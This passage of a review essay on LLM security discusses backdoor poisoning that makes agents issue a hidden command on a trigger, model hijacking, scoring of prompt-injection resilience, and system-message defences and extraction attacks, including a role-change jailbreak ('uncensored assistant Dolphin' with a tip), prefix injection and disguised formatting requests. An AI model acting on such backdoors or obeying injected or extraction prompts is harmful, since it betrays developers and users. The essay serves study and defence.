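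| Parameters | Ordinary-looking trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also did as well as unpoisoned agents on ordinary tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would find nothing wrong. The rise with model size is worrying, but three small models are weak evidence about frontier models.

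The two studies used very different numbers of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues' main poisoning rate amounted to roughly 500,000. With 2,500, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run with the rare trigger. They don't report results for the more effective trigger at that number. So a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but a reliable one that survives turning the model into an agent has so far taken far more.

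### Friendly noise and other defences against poisoning

Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, address attacks in which someone makes tiny, invisible changes to training pictures so that the finished model misclassifies a chosen image. Such changes work only if they are very precise, and disturbing them slightly can spoil the attack. For each picture x, the defender looks for noise n, within a set limit, that minimizes

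D(f(x + n), f(x)) − λ‖n‖,

where f is the partly trained model, D measures the change in its predictions, ‖n‖ is the size of the noise and λ sets how much size counts. This finds the largest disturbance that leaves the model's predictions about the same, hence "friendly". The defender adds it to the picture, along with fresh random noise at each step of training.

On CIFAR-10, this defence cut the success rate of one leading attack from 75% to zero in 20 trials, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 93.5% to 91.5%. It cut the success rate of a backdoor attack called Sleeper Agent from 83% to 22%, or to about 31% when the attacker prepared for the defence. Training with differential privacy cut Sleeper Agent's success rate further, to 13%, but accuracy dropped from 92% to 70%.

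Friendly noise is poorly suited to the attacks on LLMs described above. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so the noise would have to be added to the numbers that represent words inside the model, which would be a new and untested defence. More fundamentally, the poison in these attacks doesn't depend on precise details that noise could disrupt. Some of Hu and colleagues' documents state the malicious rule in ordinary prose, and those worked much better than sample conversations that acted it out. A document that reads like routine technical notes could also easily escape detection, although Liu and colleagues expected defenders to need only a single pass over the data to catch poison that isn't disguised by tiny changes.

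Deduplication would miss such documents too, because the attacker can word each one differently. Differential privacy limits the influence of one record, but at ε = 1 it allows 250 records together to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e²⁵⁰, which is effectively no limit. In December 2023, *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* described data filtering and similar defences as giving only moderate protection and making models less accurate. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is.

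### Model hijacking

To hijack a model, an attacker chooses a hidden task and disguises examples of it as ordinary training data. Once the model is running, the attacker sends it disguised inputs and decodes its answers. A model that sorts film reviews might also sort illegal material for the attacker. The attack compromises the model's integrity, and the owner pays for the computing and may get the blame. The attacker must be able to influence the training data and later query the model.

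None of the defences above targets hijacking specifically, so the owner has to rely on screening the data and watching for odd inputs. The attack makes most sense against models with a narrow purpose. A general chatbot will sort texts for anyone who asks, so there is little reason to hijack it except to get work its safety training would refuse. It is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could teach an LLM a whole hidden task, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor always produced essentially the same command, and they leave more flexible behaviour as an open question.

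### Do these attacks need expertise and access?

Esmradi and colleagues claim that attacks on models require expertise, time and access to model data. The access requirement is the weakest part of this claim. Krishna and colleagues stole BERT models using only queries, and extraction from GPT-2 started from ordinary prompts. Hu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows nothing about the model's design, the rest of its training data or how the developer will turn it into an agent. The claim holds if "access to model data" includes being able to publish a web page that a developer might collect, but almost everyone has that kind of access.

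However, Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both put their poisoned documents straight into the training data, so neither group showed that an outsider could get them through a developer's data collection and filtering. Both rely on earlier work for that step. Poisoning fine-tuning data may require a privileged position, such as one with a contractor who writes the examples.

How long an attack takes depends on its type. Copying a small image classifier took minutes of querying, but making a useful copy of an LLM still requires training a large model. An attacker who poisons training data may plant the documents quickly, then wait months for a developer to train on them, without knowing whether the documents were included.

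The claim about expertise holds up better, at least for whoever does an attack first. Finding out that 250 documents work and 100 don't took 72 training runs, which few attackers could pay for. But anyone can now read the result, and the gibberish in those documents was random tokens, which take no skill to write. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial chatbot model, write theirs.

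## What research did the survey call for, and what followed?

In their abstract, Esmradi and colleagues call for better security while models are in development and mention a summary of future defences, but they set out no particular research project. The same three authors' next two papers, both posted on 2 January 2024, fifteen days after the survey, are a better guide to what they thought was missing. Both are about applications. One presents the framework for scoring resistance to prompt injection, and the other tests ways to protect an assistant's system message.

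Yip and colleagues probably wrote their paper on the framework alongside the survey, not after it. The paper doesn't cite the survey, it was accepted at a 2023 conference on computer science and data engineering, and it cites a web page that they last opened in August of that year.

### How the framework produces a score

Yip and colleagues tested candidate attacks on ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 Turbo (through Microsoft's Azure service), GPT-4, Google's Bard and ChatGLM. They kept only attacks that succeeded on at least one of the five, which removed those that no longer worked on any current model and left the set of 115.

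Each attack's weight is its average impact, the mean of ChatGPT's 0-to-5 ratings of the response. Yip and colleagues prefer these ratings to an ordinary content classifier because ChatGPT explains them, while a classifier gives only a confidence score. The explanations could help a developer decide what to fix. But ChatGPT can give a fluent explanation for an inaccurate rating, and Yip and colleagues don't report checking its ratings against those of human judges. An attacker could also try to get the target to write a response that misleads ChatGPT.

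Taking the mean can, oddly, give a scam five times the weight of hate speech. The factors for toxic content are hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so a text that scored 5 for hate and 0 for everything else would get a weight of 1. The factors for fraud include how convincing, consistent and fluent the message is, and a well-written scam could easily score 5 on every factor and get a weight of 5. The difference arises mainly because the qualities of a good scam tend to occur together, while the kinds of toxic content often don't.

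Yip and colleagues reset the application being tested between attacks so that one attack doesn't affect the next. They try each attack five times, which is enough to separate attacks that nearly always work from those that nearly never do, but can miss rare successes. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of failing all five tries, in which case the framework records it as harmless to that application.

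Suppose, for example, that there are only two attacks, and the more damaging one has a weight of 3 and the other a weight of 1. An application that always blocks the more damaging attack but never the other gets three of the four possible points, so it scores 75 out of 100. An application that does the reverse scores 25. Without weights, both would score 50.

This works only if the weights don't come from the application under test. Yip and colleagues say in one place that the rated response comes from "a LLM" and in another that it comes from the attacked application. In the invented example, the first application refuses the more damaging attack. If ChatGPT rated that refusal, it would presumably give it 0, so only the successful attack would count and the score would fall from 75 to 0. The published results suggest that Yip and colleagues avoided this problem, because rating refusals at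 0 would tend to make weighted scores lower than unweighted ones, and their weighted scores are higher.

### What the two scores establish

The table adds unweighted scores, calculated as 100 minus the average attack success rate, to the results that Yip and colleagues published.

| Model | Parameters | Average attack success | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM | 6.2 billion | 68.87% | 31.1 | 38.2 |
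| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 33.91% | 66.1 | 67.3 |

Weighting raised ChatGLM's score by seven points and Llama 2's by one, so the attacks rated more damaging succeeded somewhat less often than the others. The weighting narrowed the gap between the models but didn't change their order, so a simple count of successes would have led to the same conclusion. The weights would matter more when comparing applications with similar success rates, but Yip and colleagues didn't have such a pair to compare.

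With 575 attempts on each model, the gap is too large to be due to chance. Yip and colleagues attribute it mainly to Llama 2's size and also to its newer safeguards, but their comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

The choice of attacks may also have favoured Llama 2. The five models used to select them included ChatGLM but not Llama 2, so the set could contain attacks that worked only on ChatGLM but none that worked only on Llama 2. Yip and colleagues don't report how many attacks qualified through ChatGLM alone, so this may explain very little of the gap or a good part of it.

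They argue that the result "substantiates the effectiveness of the framework" because it agrees with the common view that newer models are more resilient. This is weak support. A score that measured nothing would still have put Llama 2 first half the time, whereas it would have put five models in the expected order only once in 120 times. The paper's conclusion then presents the greater resilience of newer models as a finding, which is circular because they had already assumed it to validate the framework.

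Yip and colleagues also note that, as expected, the model with the higher attack success rate got the lower resilience score. But they calculate the score from the success rates, so a large mismatch between the two was hardly possible.

A better check would be to hold back some of the attacks, score a dozen models on the rest, and see whether the scores predict how the models do on those held back. Unpublished attacks would be better still. Many of the 115 came from public web pages, and Yip and colleagues say that Llama 2's safeguards make it more resistant to *existing* attacks. A developer who trained a model to refuse everything on those pages could get an excellent score without making it much harder for someone to invent a new attack.

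The framework is also better suited to chatbots than to assistants that take actions. The bake-sale email that puts "buy flour" in Maria's calendar is a successful indirect injection, but the text it produces contains no hatred, fraud or falsehood. ChatGPT would probably rate it 0 on every factor, so the attack would have no weight, and an application would lose no points even if the attack succeeded every time. Yip and colleagues allow users to add factors, such as negative opinions of a company that is worried about its reputation. Unauthorized actions could be another factor, but the rater would then need to see what the assistant did as well as what it wrote.

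### Other attempts at measurement

Liu, Jia and colleagues were already working on the same problem. They posted their paper, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, in October 2023, two months before the survey appeared online, so the survey can't have prompted it. They complained that existing work was limited to case studies. They tested five attacks and ten defences on ten models and seven tasks, and released their software so that others could run the same tests.

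Their framework starts from a general description of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions or data into an application's input so that it produces the result the attacker wants. The attacks known at the time are special cases of this, and the researchers combined several to make a new one. Because the description doesn't refer to harm, a tester can judge whether an attack succeeded without first deciding how bad the result was. The flour entry would count as a success, but it would count as much as a stolen password, which is the problem that Yip and colleagues' weights were meant to solve. The two approaches would work well together, since a tester could use the framework to judge whether an attack succeeded and the weights to judge how much the success matters.

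The benchmark by Liu and colleagues was meant to be a common standard and appeared at USENIX Security, a leading security conference, but it didn't settle how to measure prompt injection. In *PIArena*, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) still describe the lack of a unified platform for evaluating prompt injection as a critical gap. Two of them, Runpeng Geng and Jinyuan Jia, had helped build the 2023 benchmark. They argue that without such a platform it is hard to compare defences or tell whether one that works on one task will work on another. They also note that many defences looked effective at first but later proved less robust, as Jia and colleagues had also found.

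The idea of a single resilience score has also come back in *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025), which combines three metrics into a "Unified Resilience Score" and applies it to four models. GPT-4 scored highest, while Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and Flan-T5-Large, a much smaller model from Google, refused less consistently and lost more performance under attack. Llama 3 came out about a year after GPT-4, so this is a counterexample to the rule that newer models are more resilient. Size or the amount of safety training may matter more than age.

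The paper takes GPT-4's lead as confirmation that large-scale safety training works, but GPT-4 also differs from the other models in size, training data and much else. Testing the effect of safety training would require comparing versions of the same model with and without it.

Even with better weights, a fixed list of attacks can't represent attackers who learn from failed attempts. Abdelnabi, Choi and colleagues (2025) ran a public challenge, *LLMail-Inject*, in which people could adapt their indirect injections to the defences they faced. Sahar Abdelnabi had also worked on the 2023 paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. A challenge like this is closer to what a real application faces, but it is harder to repeat. Next year's entrants will be different people with more experience, so a lower score might mean a worse application or better attackers. A company that wants to know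 whether last month's update made its assistant weaker still needs a fixed list, preferably a private one.

It is hard to find later work that the survey clearly influenced. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal cite it as one of thirteen references for the general statement that security threats have grown as LLMs have spread, but they don't credit it there with an idea or a line of research.

### Protecting the system message

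Chan, Yip and Esmradi's other paper of January 2024 is *Detection and Defense Against Prominent Attacks on Preconditioned LLM-Integrated Virtual Assistants*. "Preconditioned" means that the developer has used a system message to set up the assistant, for instance as a shop's customer service agent that discusses only the shop's products. The more a developer relies on the system message, the more an attacker gains by overriding it. The researchers tested three defences, which they call a reference key, an LLM evaluator and a Self-Reminder.

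One way to use a reference key is to instruct the model, in the system message, to include a secret code in every answer. The application removes the code before the user sees the answer. If the code is missing, the model has probably stopped following the system message, and the application can withhold the answer. This takes few resources and should catch an attack that makes the model drop all its instructions. It wouldn't catch one that makes the model do something extra while still following its instructions, as in the flour example. An attacker who gets the model to reveal its system message would also learn the code and could have the model include it in the answer.

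An LLM evaluator is a second model that judges whether an answer fits the assistant's purpose, and it has the same drawbacks as the auxiliary safety models described earlier. A self-reminder typically adds a sentence to the user's message telling the model to keep to its original instructions. Because the model processes this sentence in the same sequence as the attacker's text, the reminder can make the model less likely to follow the attacker's instructions but can't rule it out.

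Chan and colleagues conclude that all three can accurately identify and counteract attacks. Their abstract gives no success rates and describes the test set only as "prominent attack techniques", which suggests the attacks were well known and not designed to beat these defences. StruQ and SecAlign also looked excellent at first on that kind of test. The three defences are probably worth having against people who copy attacks from the web, but there is little reason yet to expect them to protect against more than that.

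Other researchers have concentrated on attacks that extract the system message. *Raccoon* (2024), a benchmark for these attacks, tests them singly and in combination. One example tells the model that it is an uncensored assistant called Dolphin and that each time it obeys, it and its mother will receive a $2,000 tip. Prefix injection, which dictates how the answer begins, still worked well on almost all the models when defences were in place. Combinations were less predictable. Prefix injection combined with a trick that the benchmark calls "special case" failed on the two open-source models but worked quite well on others. A developer therefore can't assume that a defence tested on one model will work as well on another.

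Extraction also works on products in use. *Prompt leaking*, an entry in the attack database of Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing LLM applications, summarises an experiment on 1,200 deployed applications across six commercial platforms. Content from the system message was revealed by 1,064 of them (89%), and by 81% even on the most resistant platform. According to the entry, models are vulnerable when a request for the hidden text looks like a harmless formatting or encoding job. This resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, since a model may have learned to refuse a plain request for its instructions but not a request to turn the text above into a table.

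The harm from a leak depends on what the system message contains. Many contain little more than "be polite and discuss only our products", and a competitor who reads that gains almost nothing. Leaking a password or a customer's details would be serious, and the high rate of leaks is a good reason never to include either. The leaked text can also help an attacker write a more convincing override, because they know which rules to get around.

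Someone who can change the system message can do more damage than someone who reads it. A user who tricks a chatbot usually affects only their own conversation, but an altered system message affects everyone who uses the application until the developer notices. The attacker may not need access to the developer's files. Some systems have a model rewrite the system message in response to feedback, and an attacker can submit fake feedback that rewards harmful answers or asks for fewer refusals. A reference key checks whether the assistant is obeying the system message, and a self-reminder encourages it to obey, so neither would help once the assistant is following the attacker's version.
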